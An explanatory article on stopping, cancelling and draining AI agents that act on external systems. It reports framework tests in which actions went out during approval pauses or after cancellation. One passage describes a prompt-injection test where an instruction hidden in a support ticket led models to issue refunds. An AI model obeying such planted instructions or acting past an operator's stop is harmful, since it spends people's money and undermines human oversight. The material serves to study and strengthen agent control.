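# Kill switches and draining for AI agents that act on external systems

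## How an agent's action reaches the outside world, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step of a task, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks another. Many steps only read or compute, but some change things outside the agent's own system, such as paying a customer, sending an email, or writing to another company's database. These steps are *external actions*. A kill switch for an agent is a control that lets a human operator stop it from taking any more of them.

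Ending the process is enough to stop a program that only computes. An agent that moves money is harder to stop because its actions are in several places when the operator presses the switch. Some have already taken effect. Others are crossing a network or waiting in a queue that survives the agent's process, and a few will be sent again later because some software automatically resends whatever seems to have failed. Ending the process affects few of these actions and may erase the only record of them. So the operator also has to account for the actions already under way, which is the purpose of draining. Operators usually stop a *run*, which is one execution of an agent on one task, including any sub-agents it starts.

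### The path of one refund

Suppose that a shop's agent has to refund 80 euros to a customer through an outside payment company.

The refund starts as text. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, "refund") and its arguments (the customer and the amount). The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works* in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) makes it a design rule that the program around the model should treat a reply as a request and decide separately whether to act on it. If the software discards the text at this stage, no money moves. One reply may contain several calls, though, and the software has to discard all of them.

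Tools that the model's provider runs itself are an exception. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the work is normally complete by the time the reply reaches the operator's code. A switch in that code is too late to stop those calls and can only block the next request to the model.

Next, the agent framework, the program around the model that Joshi calls the "harness", schedules the call. It checks whether the call has permission to run, may ask a person to approve it, and often starts several calls in parallel. The framework can still prevent the refund entirely if it checks for a stop order immediately before each call starts. Checking only once per model reply would let a whole group of calls through. Joshi's rule is that no new tool call or model request should begin after a stop, but Joshi's own harness did not fully meet it. *Stop Means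 Stop* (Khan, 2026) found gaps in the stop controls of all six frameworks it tested.

The call then goes to the *executor*, the software that carries out the calls an agent proposes. In larger systems, the executor is a pool of workers that each take the next entry from a shared queue. The queue is often on a separate server, so the naive kill switch works worst at this stage. The operator ends the agent's process and the screen shows that the agent has stopped, but the workers keep paying refunds from the queue. A stop can still prevent our refund at this stage, but only if it reaches the queue or the workers.

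A worker now takes the entry and sends the request to the payment company. The refund is *in flight* from its release for sending until someone records its final outcome. The operator's side loses full control once the request is sent, so a *gate* is placed just before sending. A gate is a checkpoint outside the agent that every external action must pass. After sending, the operator can only ask for the action to stop. Killing the worker closes the connection, but the payment company may already have the request, and its software may well finish processing it anyway. Time limits have the same weakness. In one of its modes, Joshi's harness reported that a command had exceeded its three-second limit, but the command kept running and completed its side effect.

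At some point the payment company commits the refund. The *commit point* of an action is the moment after which the sender can no longer withdraw it on its own. Khan's examples are the handing-off of an email for delivery and the request that captures a payment. The customer may not notice anything at the commit point. Money can take days to show up in an account, but that delay doesn't entitle the shop to recall it. The commit point can also come well after sending. If an email service holds each message for a minute and lets the sender withdraw it, a stop can still prevent delivery during that minute. Once the refund has committed, no stop can prevent it. The shop can then only attempt *compensation*, a new action meant to offset the earlier one. For a refund, this would be a new charge to the customer, who may object.

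Last, the worker receives the reply and passes it to the model, which may propose another action, such as an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. A stop can still prevent that email. But if the stop kills the worker before the reply arrives, the reply goes unread, and a refund that succeeded looks unfinished. A well-built system still accepts the reply after a stop and writes it to an *action ledger*, a durable record of each external action. The system creates each entry before sending the action and updates it with whatever it learns about the outcome.

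### Halt, cancel and drain

People use "stop" for at least three different things, and the differences matter most for actions in flight.

A *halt* is an operator's order to start no more external actions within a stated scope, such as one run or every run that issues refunds. It does not affect requests that have already been sent, and some workers may miss it, for example because they were offline when it was issued. A halt therefore also needs a *fence*, which is a rule at the gate or the receiving service that rejects actions from a halted or outdated run, however late they arrive.

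To *cancel* is to ask a worker or remote service to stop work it has started. The recipient may ignore the request or receive it too late. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, a server may disregard a cancellation if it has already finished the work or if the work cannot be cancelled, and the notice may arrive after the server has sent its reply. In A2A, a protocol agents use to hand tasks to one another, cancellation is also attempted, "but success is not guaranteed", according to the survey of stop controls in *Airlock* (2026).

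Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that honours a cancellation should not respond to the cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives afterwards. This is sensible for a search that nobody needs any more, but for a refund, the late response is the best evidence of whether the customer got the money. A client that follows the recommendation discards that evidence, so cancelling can prevent the operator from learning an outcome they were about to find out.

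To *drain* an agent is to accept no new actions and bring every in-flight action to a recorded status, even if that status is "unknown" for now. In Google Cloud's *Stop a running Dataflow pipeline*, the manual for a data-processing service, a drain stops the intake of new data but finishes everything the pipeline has already taken in, whereas a cancel drops that data. Finishing the backlog is right when the aim is to lose no data. But a shop that has just discovered a fault in its refund agent needs to hold the waiting refunds until somebody has looked at them. Operators should therefore know whether a "drain" button finishes the waiting work or holds it.

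### Why a lost reply leaves the outcome open

If the payment company's reply arrives, the shop knows what happened. If no reply arrives within the worker's time limit, the worker stops waiting and reports a timeout, which several different sequences of events could have caused.

When a program's call to another computer fails, the program may not know whether the call was carried out. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes this problem in a system built at Xerox, which let a program on one machine call a procedure on another almost as if it were local. The caller's machine sends a call packet, and the other machine runs the procedure and sends back a result packet. If the call returns normally, the procedure ran exactly once. If the caller gets an error, the procedure ran once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". Calls have no time limit, because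 local calls have none either, so the caller keeps waiting as long as the other machine answers periodic probes.

Callers of a payment service mostly set a timeout. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, lists three histories that may lie behind a timeout: the service never executed the request, it executed the request but the response was lost, or the request is still on its way and will take effect later. The caller can't tell them apart at the time. Setting a timeout makes the third case common, and that case complicates stopping an agent because a check made right after the timeout finds no refund, and the refund then appears. Waiting before checking helps only if the service guarantees a *commit bound*, a latest time by which an accepted request has either taken effect or never will. According to Li, few services document one.

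An action has an *unknown outcome* when the sender has no reliable evidence whether it took effect. Database engineers also call this "in doubt" or "indeterminate". Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, stress that "unknown" describes only the sender's records, since the effect either occurred or did not. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, separate the effect channel, through which an action changes the world, from the response channel, through which the agent learns the result. A missing response is weak evidence about whether the action took effect, so software that records every timeout as a failure will record some completed refunds as failed.

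Adding more acknowledgements does not fix this, as the two generals problem shows. Halpern and Moses (1990) call it "coordinated attack" in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two generals camp on opposite hills. They win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B will not attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge that, and so on.

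No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose that some plan did guarantee one, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which any such plan succeeds. That number cannot be zero, because B would then never have heard of the attack. The general who sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

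If the shop acknowledged the payment company's reply, and the company acknowledged that, the doubt would only move to whoever sent the last message. But the shop's problem is easier than that of the generals, who need to act at the same moment, each sure of the other. The shop only needs to find out eventually what the payment company did, and it can if a later inquiry gets through and the company has kept a record. This later inquiry is called *reconciliation*. The shop may therefore still learn what happened to a particular refund, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement after any fixed number of messages.

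### Retries, idempotency keys and durable workflows

When a call times out, most software tries again. Trofimov and Novikov define a *retry* as a second attempt at the same logical operation. If the first attempt at a refund worked and only the reply was lost, the retry pays the customer again, for a total of 160 euros. Retries can come from the network library, the worker, the queue or the model itself. When several layers retry independently, their counts multiply, so two layers that each try three times can make nine attempts. A retry can also go out after a halt, even though the agent proposed the refund before it, unless a check at the gate stops it.

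The standard protection against paying twice is an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with an action so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and not perform it again. Birrell and Nelson's system used an early form of this. Each call packet carried a call identifier with a sequence number, and the receiving machine discarded any packet whose number was no higher than the last one it had seen from that caller. In the convention of the payment company Stripe, which Li's test environment copies for charges, a request that repeats a key returns the original result if its details are the same and is rejected if they differ. An idempotency key cannot stop a payment, however. If the first attempt never arrived, the receiver processes a retry with the same key as a new request and pays out, even if a halt has been ordered.

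A *durable workflow engine*, such as Temporal, is software that records the progress of a long task step by step so that the task can resume after a crash, possibly on another machine. Killing a process closely resembles a crash, so the engine may well resume the run within seconds. A stop therefore has to go through the engine, or through a gate that the resumed run must also pass. Some agent frameworks, as Khan points out, recover by re-running an interrupted step from its beginning, so an external action early in that step can happen twice.

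### A batch of 1,000 refunds

Suppose the shop's agent has 1,000 refunds of 80 euros to pay, 80,000 euros in total. All 1,000 are in the executor's queue from the start. The workers send 5 a second, and each call takes 2 seconds from sending to reply. If nothing stops them, they will send the last refund after about 200 seconds.

The operator halts the batch after 138 seconds. At 5 refunds per second, the workers have sent 138 × 5 = 690 by then. The 5 × 2 = 10 sent in the last 2 seconds are in flight, with no reply yet. The other 680 have settled, meaning the payment company has confirmed them, and 310 are still in the queue.

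| Position at 138 seconds | Refunds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 680 | €54,400 |
| In flight | 10 | €800 |
| Queued | 310 | €24,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | €80,000 |

For any steady stream of actions, the number in flight is the sending rate multiplied by the time each call takes. If the payment company slowed down to 20 seconds a call and the shop added enough workers to keep up the rate, 100 refunds would be in flight when a halt took effect. The queue shrinks by 400 euros' worth of refunds every second, so if a halt took 62 seconds to reach the workers, the queue would be empty by then.

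At the moment of the halt, the payment company may have committed anywhere from none to all ten of the refunds in flight. The shop has paid out between 54,400 and 55,200 euros, and it cannot determine the exact amount from its own records.

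## Choosing how much to stop and how abruptly

At 138 seconds into the refund batch, the shop's operator has to decide how much to stop and how abruptly. The operator could stop a single refund, the refund tool, the whole run or every agent in the company. The method can range from letting refunds already sent finish to killing the workers. Some of the harm will continue if the stop is too narrow, and a stop that is too abrupt can do damage of its own.

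### How much to stop

The operator should stop only what the fault affects. If one refund in a batch of 1,000 has the wrong amount and no worker has sent it yet, the operator can hold that refund and leave the other 999 alone. If the refund tool converts currencies wrongly, every run that uses it has the same problem, so the operator should stop the tool. If a customer is tricking the agent into paying refunds, the operator should block the agent's actions for that customer across all runs and tools.

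Often the agent has misread its instructions, and the fault lies in one run. Stopping that run must also stop any sub-agents it has started. Joshi's harness does this and also withdraws every approval request that is still open. Otherwise somebody could click "approve" ten minutes later and start an action for a run that the operator had already stopped.

Disabling a single tool may not prevent the effect the operator wants to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that when an agent loses access to a tool, its program may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. For example, an agent that can't issue refunds might send store credit instead. It is safer to define the scope of a stop by effect, such as "anything that pays money out", than by the tool's name.

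An operator can only select actions that carry the right labels. For this reason, EU rules require trading firms to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. For an agent, each entry in the action ledger would need to record at least the run, parent run, tool, customer and credential.

When the operator can't locate the fault, stopping too much is usually better than stopping too little for payments. A correct refund that arrives an hour late does the customer little harm, but the shop may never recover a wrong one. For small faults such as slight data drift or an unplanned bill, however, Bigelow, writing for the trade publication TechTarget, advises against a global hard stop. People may also hesitate to press a switch that stops everything, so they can act sooner if they have a narrower one. Some commercial products offer stops of several sizes.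 MuleSoft, for example, lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole customer account.

Many agents offer less choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that ran autonomously had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment.

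### Four manners of stopping

For payments, the default should be to refuse new actions and drain those in flight. In the refund batch, the gate closes at 138 seconds, replies to the ten refunds in flight arrive within about 2 seconds, and the 310 unsent refunds stay in the queue. This protects the shop's records, because the shop knows what happened to all 690 refunds it sent. A drain needs a deadline because some replies never arrive.

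A drain can still leave work half done when two actions belong together. Suppose an agent has charged a customer for a replacement item but has not yet ordered it. The order is a new action, so the gate refuses it, and the customer has paid for an item that has not been ordered. The operator can either allow orders that customers have already paid for or give a person a list of those orders to complete.

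A pause stops new actions but keeps the agent's state, including its conversation and its place in the queue. Bigelow calls this a "session quarantine". It suits a slow batch that may contain an error. If an agent sends one invoice a minute and an accountant suspects the tax rate is wrong, leaving the rest of the batch unfinished for ten minutes while the accountant checks does little harm, and the agent can resume from the same place if the rate is right. However, the saved state goes out of date as prices and permissions change, and a single signal can restart the agent. A pause is therefore a poor choice when the agent itself is suspect. For example, if a hostile email has hijacked the agent's instructions, the saved state still includes that email.

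Cancelling is right for a long operation that does harm as it runs. Suppose an agent uses a single tool call to have a mailing service email 50,000 customers at 100 messages a second, and the messages contain other people's addresses. The call is one action that takes 500 seconds. If an operator notices after 60 seconds and chooses to drain, the call will continue and the remaining 44,000 messages will go out. Cancelling might prevent most of them, but some customers would already have the message, and the operator would not know how many until the service reported back. The operator should therefore request cancellation and keep listening for the result.

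The most abrupt way to stop an agent is to kill its process and cut its connections. This works on an agent that no longer responds to orders, but it leaves replies unread and records half-written. Perez adds that cutting the electrical power may destroy the logs too. A kill is reasonable for a runaway loop, such as an agent that calls the same paid search service thousands of times, because none of the replies is worth waiting for and the run has no state worth keeping. The operator should still close the gate first, because a durable workflow engine may restart the run.

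A leaked credential also calls for an abrupt stop, which means revoking the credential rather than killing the process. If somebody has stolen the key to the shop's payment account, killing the agent does not stop the thief, who has a copy. Draining first would only give the thief more time. The shop should revoke the key at once, even though its own unsent refunds will then fail, and use a new key to check what happened to the refunds in flight.

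### When a kill does more harm than a drain

A rough sum shows when killing a worker is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the kill prevents an action in flight, *h* the harm if the action goes through, and *c* the cost of finding out afterwards what happened. If waiting would bring a reply, killing the worker is better only when

*p* × *h* > *c*

If a wrong refund is 80 euros and looking up its outcome costs 5 euros of staff time, killing the workers has to prevent more than 5/80, or about 6%, of the refunds in flight to be worthwhile. It probably won't, because the payment company receives each request almost as soon as the worker sends it. Killing the workers at 138 seconds would save almost nothing and leave ten unknown outcomes, which would cost about 50 euros to look up.

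The mass mailing, by contrast, favors an abrupt stop. The service could still hold back any message it has not yet sent, so *p* may be high, and exposing 44,000 customers' data is far worse than having to count the messages afterwards.

Draining also prolongs the harm if the "drain" button finishes the backlog, as Dataflow's does. The shop would then pay out the 24,800 euros still in the queue.

### Stop categories for machines

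Machine builders have standard terms for this choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, by the robot maker Universal Robots, summarises them. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop under power, then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

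According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, and must override all other functions in all modes. Category 2 is not acceptable when there is danger. *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode.

A machine may need its power left on during an emergency so that it can brake, because heavy parts coast without it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the machine's zone of operation during this "coast down period". Perez gives two other examples of harm from abrupt stops. Cutting the power to a chemical plant can release the heat and pressure that the running process was controlling. An escalator's emergency stop can injure riders, which is why some escalators slow down gently for ordinary halts.

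Two of the categories apply easily to agents. Draining and then shutting down corresponds to category 1. A pause corresponds to category 2, so it is not enough when the agent is dangerous.

Category 0 is easier to get wrong because the standard refers to power to the machine's *actuators*, the parts that move things, and an agent's process is more like the controller. The agent's actuators are the workers and the credentials that let them pay. Killing the agent's process while the workers keep running is like switching off a robot's control panel and leaving its motors on. The equivalent of category 0 is to close the gate or revoke the credential, though refunds already in flight will still continue.

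The rule that a stop overrides other functions is also worth copying, so a halt should take priority over retries, scheduled jobs and earlier approvals.

### Kill functions in trading

Under *Article 12 Kill functionality* of RTS 6, a 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all of the trading venues it uses. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms do not need a single button and may combine switches with procedures, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them. If a firm does have a single button, ESMA wants "adequate and gradual procedures" around it to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

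Article 12 does not cover orders that have already executed. The firm holds the resulting position and has to trade out of it, which is a form of compensation. The EU's rules for trading venues, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), do provide for cancelling or revoking completed transactions when the venue's own systems malfunction.

A trading order waits at the exchange until somebody takes the other side, and the firm can usually withdraw it before then, so its commit point comes some time after sending. The shop's refunds commit almost as soon as they are sent, so a kill function has to stop them before they go out.

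The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, works at that earlier point. As the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), brokers must have controls that prevent the entry of erroneous orders and of orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The EU's article 12 instead covers withdrawing orders the firm has already sent, and neither rule reverses a trade.

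The SEC's order against Knight Capital describes the best-known failure to stop. Knight was a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares. In July 2012, a Knight technician failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that routed its orders. That server still held an old function, and the new software reused the flag that activated it. Years earlier, Knight had moved the check the old function relied on to detect when an order was complete, so when the market opened on 1 August, the server kept sending orders for customer requests that had already been filled.

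Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on them, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Senior staff at Knight saw positions building up when the market opened in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

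A function that only cancels unexecuted orders would have done nothing about the trades already made, so Knight needed to refuse new orders early and broadly. Stopping the one faulty server would have been enough at first, but nobody knew which one it was. Disconnecting the whole router would have interrupted correct customer orders too, but it is hard to imagine that costing as much as the $10 million a minute Knight was losing. Knight should have stopped first and diagnosed the fault afterwards.

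One way to build this in is to make stopping the default. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when monitoring at OpenAI flags an agent as dangerous, responders must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. But the time limit has to suit how quickly the harm happens. The shop's whole batch takes 200 seconds, so a 30-minute limit would expire long after the last refund.

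### What the EU AI Act requires

Few AI laws require a stop control. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to suspend its use if the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk.

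The Act does not define a safe state. Perez also criticises it for leaving open who may order a stop, on what evidence, and when operation may resume. A useful definition for an agent would be that no new action can start, every action in flight has a recorded status, and nothing can leave a queue without a person's decision.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals give late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the reasons. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Machinery is now outside the Act's direct application, and the European Commission can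 set AI requirements for it under the separate Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk in either category.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, comes closer to the choices an operator faces. According to Perez, it would require large developers to be able to take four separate measures: stop the model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. Developers that receive an order to stop would also have to preserve the model and its operating data. The bill does not specify a sequence for the measures.

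### Matching the stop to the situation

The table assumes that the operator has a gate that can select actions by run, tool, customer and credential.

| Situation | Scope | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong refund, still in the queue | That refund | Refuse it and let the rest continue |
| Faulty refund tool | Every action that pays money out, in all runs | Refuse new actions and drain |
| Wrong batch at 5 refunds a second | The run and its sub-agents | Refuse new actions, drain, and hold the queue |
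| Wrong batch at one invoice a minute | The run and its sub-agents | Pause and keep state |
| Customer tricking the agent | That customer, in all runs and tools | Refuse new actions and drain; do not resume the same conversation |
| Harmful mass mailing under way | That one call | Cancel, and keep listening for the result |
| Runaway loop | The run and its sub-agents | Close the gate, then kill the process |
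| Leaked credential | Everything that uses the credential | Revoke it at once, then check outcomes with a new one |
| Unknown cause, harm growing fast | Everything that might share the fault | Refuse new actions and drain; narrow the scope once the cause is known |

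## Checking what an agent framework does when told to stop

The table above assumes a gate outside the agent, but many operators have only the controls that come with their agent framework, usually an approval pause, a way to cancel a run and a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* reports Khan's July 2026 tests of these controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Each framework failed at least one test.

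### Four conditions for a true stop

Khan holds the frameworks to four conditions:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, no consequential external action in that run takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When the run resumes, actions that took effect before the pause do not happen again.
4. Once the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

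Khan infers these conditions from the names and documentation of the frameworks' controls, which imply them but do not guarantee them, and leaves the maintainers to decide which failures are bugs. Developers do seem to expect the controls to meet these conditions. In *STOP*, a thread on the LangGraph makers' forum, a developer asks how a Stop button can immediately end a run, including "any tool calls", and the reply recommends cancelling the run. But according to *Airlock*, cancelling a LangGraph run only stops its worker, and a tool call may already have started.

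Khan's tests are small programs that contain no language model. Each program plays back a fixed set of tool calls, uses one of the framework's controls, and then compares what the framework reported with a log of when each action took effect. A failure points to the framework because the calls don't vary between runs, as a model's might. Khan got identical verdicts in at least three computing environments.

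### An action runs beside a pending approval

Suppose the model proposes two tool calls in one reply: a refund that needs a person's approval, and an email telling the customer the money is on its way.

1. The framework starts both calls in the same step.
2. The refund call asks for approval and pauses.
3. The email call sends the email.
4. The step ends, and the operator sees "waiting for approval".
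5. The operator rejects the refund, but the customer already has the email.

The refund waits, but the operator sees a paused run and assumes that nothing else is happening. Reacting faster would not help, because the email goes out before the question reaches the screen. In one of Khan's demonstrations, a LangGraph workflow that was waiting for approval sent a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

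All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action failed this test. They also failed the rejection condition, because a rejection cannot undo an action that has already taken effect. Khan left CrewAI out of this comparison because it has no such pause and its human review comes after a tool has run.

In LangGraph, the cause is how the framework schedules work. A workflow consists of *nodes*, small units of code, and each step runs all the ready nodes together. A pause in one node keeps the next step from starting, but the other nodes in the current step keep running.

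Khan tested 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause and one to three external actions. While the approval was pending, all 577 actions in the same step as the pause took effect, but none of the 363 actions after the pause did, nor did any of the 331 actions due in later steps on other branches. A developer can therefore keep a LangGraph action from running before approval by placing it after the pause.

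Khan does not argue that an approval should freeze the whole run. Lookups and calculations can continue.

### An action repeats on resume

Suppose that a single LangGraph node pays a refund and then asks a person to approve a follow-up letter.

1. The node pays the customer 80 euros.
2. The node asks for approval of the letter, and the run pauses.
3. The person approves, and LangGraph runs the node again from its first line.
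4. The node pays the customer another 80 euros.

LangGraph and LangGraph.js both failed this test. LangGraph's documentation mentions that a node restarts from the beginning, but the person approving the letter has no reason to know that.

The other frameworks that Khan could test passed because they keep a record of finished work. Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK store the results of completed turns with the saved run, and LlamaIndex Workflows restores the progress of each step. Khan could not test CrewAI because it cannot save the state of a group of agents that use tools.

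In the 1,000 random workflows, LangGraph reran the paused node every time but did not repeat actions in other nodes that had finished. Moving the external action into a separate node or to a point after the pause prevents it from being repeated.

This does not help with another fault that Khan reported to LangGraph's maintainers. If the program crashes while LangGraph is saving its progress, LangGraph may run a finished node again. Whether it does can depend on the computer, even when the crash comes at the same point. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated action.

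### An action takes effect after a cancellation or a timeout

Suppose a tool spends five seconds checking a customer's account before it pays a refund.

1. The tool starts checking the account.
2. After two seconds, the operator cancels the run.
3. The framework reports the cancellation.
4. Three seconds later, the tool pays the refund.

Whether a framework can stop a running tool depends largely on how the tool is written. The framework can cancel an asynchronous Python tool whenever the tool is waiting for something. A synchronous tool often occupies a thread until it finishes, and Python has no safe way to interrupt a thread from outside.

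When the tool ran on a thread, all five Python frameworks let the action go ahead after being told to stop. When the tool was asynchronous, LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK prevented it. LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous code, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a *promise*, its object for unfinished work. The same cancel button can therefore stop some tools but not others, and the operator cannot tell from the screen which ones it will stop.

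Even a pass covers only requests that the tool has not yet sent.

Joshi found a similar fault in the harness described earlier. When a user pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect in all three trials.

A timeout can go wrong in the same way as a cancellation. Suppose the refund tool has a three-second limit. The framework reports a timeout at three seconds, but the tool still pays the refund at five. This is arguably worse than a failed cancellation because a retry often follows.

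The frameworks handled time limits in different ways:

- LangGraph.js reported the timeout, and the action took effect afterwards.
- LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework also failed, but neither had a time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.
- The OpenAI Agents SDK cancelled asynchronous tools cleanly. It refused to accept a time limit on a synchronous tool at all, so a developer finds out about the problem before the agent runs.
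- CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and the action had taken effect. The report was true, but the limit had stopped nothing.
- LlamaIndex Workflows passed. However, Khan also found a public report of a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out.

Khan's LangGraph test used an outside time limit, so it does not show how LangGraph's built-in limits behave. LangGraph has had built-in time limits for individual asynchronous nodes since version 1.2.0, according to the changelog of its maker, LangChain, and Khan tested version 1.2.7. Effloow Lab (2026) tried the built-in limit in version 1.2.1. The limit cancelled an asynchronous node, and LangGraph would not compile a workflow that set a limit on a synchronous one.

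### Results by framework

In this table, "fails" means that an action took effect when Khan's conditions say it should not have.

| Framework | Beside a pending approval | Repeat on resume | Cancel, tool on a thread | Cancel, asynchronous tool | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Fails | Fails | Fails | Clean | Fails (outside limit) |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Fails | Clean | Fails | No result | Clean |
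| Microsoft Agent Framework | Fails | Clean | Fails | Clean | Fails (outside limit) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Fails | Clean | Fails | Clean | Clean, or refuses the limit |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | No result | Fails | No result | Reports only after the action |
| LangGraph.js | Fails | Fails | Not applicable | Fails | Fails |

The clean cells show that these failures are avoidable. Three frameworks, for example, resume without repeating work, so repetition is a design choice. But no framework is clean in every column. An operator who switched from LangGraph to the OpenAI Agents SDK to avoid repeated payments would still have other actions going out while one awaits approval.

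### How often this happens with real models

An action can run while an approval request is pending only if the two start together. In many agents, this depends on whether the model proposes several tool calls in one reply.

Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each task 100 times per model. GPT-4o proposed the consequential action together with a lookup in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool. The figure was 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for DeepSeek V4-flash.

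Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks most likely to cause the problem. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with a leaked action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 | 9% |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,200 | 215 | 18% |

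The action leaked every time a model proposed the calls together. Results with GPT-4o were similar on other frameworks, with leaks in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js. No actions leaked when Khan sent them through SoundGate, an external gate built for the study.

Khan wrote the tasks and picked three that tend to produce parallel calls, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often ordinary agents leak. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both released in 2024, account for 189 of the 215 leaks, and newer models may behave differently.

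The design of the test workflow also matters. The models proposed a consequential action alongside a harmless lookup, but Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. A shop would normally attach the approval to the refund, so only the lookup would run while the refund waited. In the random workflows, the 363 actions behind a pause did wait.

The more realistic danger is a task with two consequential actions, where one needs approval and the other is sent at the same time. Khan gave GPT-4o five such tasks, one of which was to deploy software and notify a team. The model put both actions in the same reply in all 500 runs.

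The models were more cautious on tasks that Khan did not write. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in retail and air travel. Both models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential action also contained a lookup. Of GPT-4o's 52 replies with a consequential action, 9 contained two or more, while none of Claude's contained more than one.

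These models, then, usually avoid the problem because they tend to propose actions one at a time. The framework doesn't require this, and 45 of the 115 retail tasks need at least two consequential actions, so the problem could often arise. An attacker can also induce a model to propose actions together. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund inside a support ticket, GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Llama did so in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The refund took effect during the approval pause in all 121 of those runs, though Khan again used a workflow with the pause on a separate branch.

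Khan also searched public bug trackers and found 13 reports of these failures, filed between March 2025 and May 2026 for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six describe actions repeated on resume, two describe failed cancellations, and five concern several approvals pending at once. None of those five describes an action going out while somebody was deciding, so the evidence for that failure still comes from Khan's own experiments. The other eight confirm that users run into repeated actions and failed cancellations outside the laboratory. The reports don't show how often any of these failures happen, because nobody knows how many runs they come from.

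### Does a durable workflow engine solve this?

Developers who run into these problems are often told to move to a durable workflow engine. Khan therefore ran the same tests on one such engine, Temporal, with automatic retries switched off so they could not affect the results.

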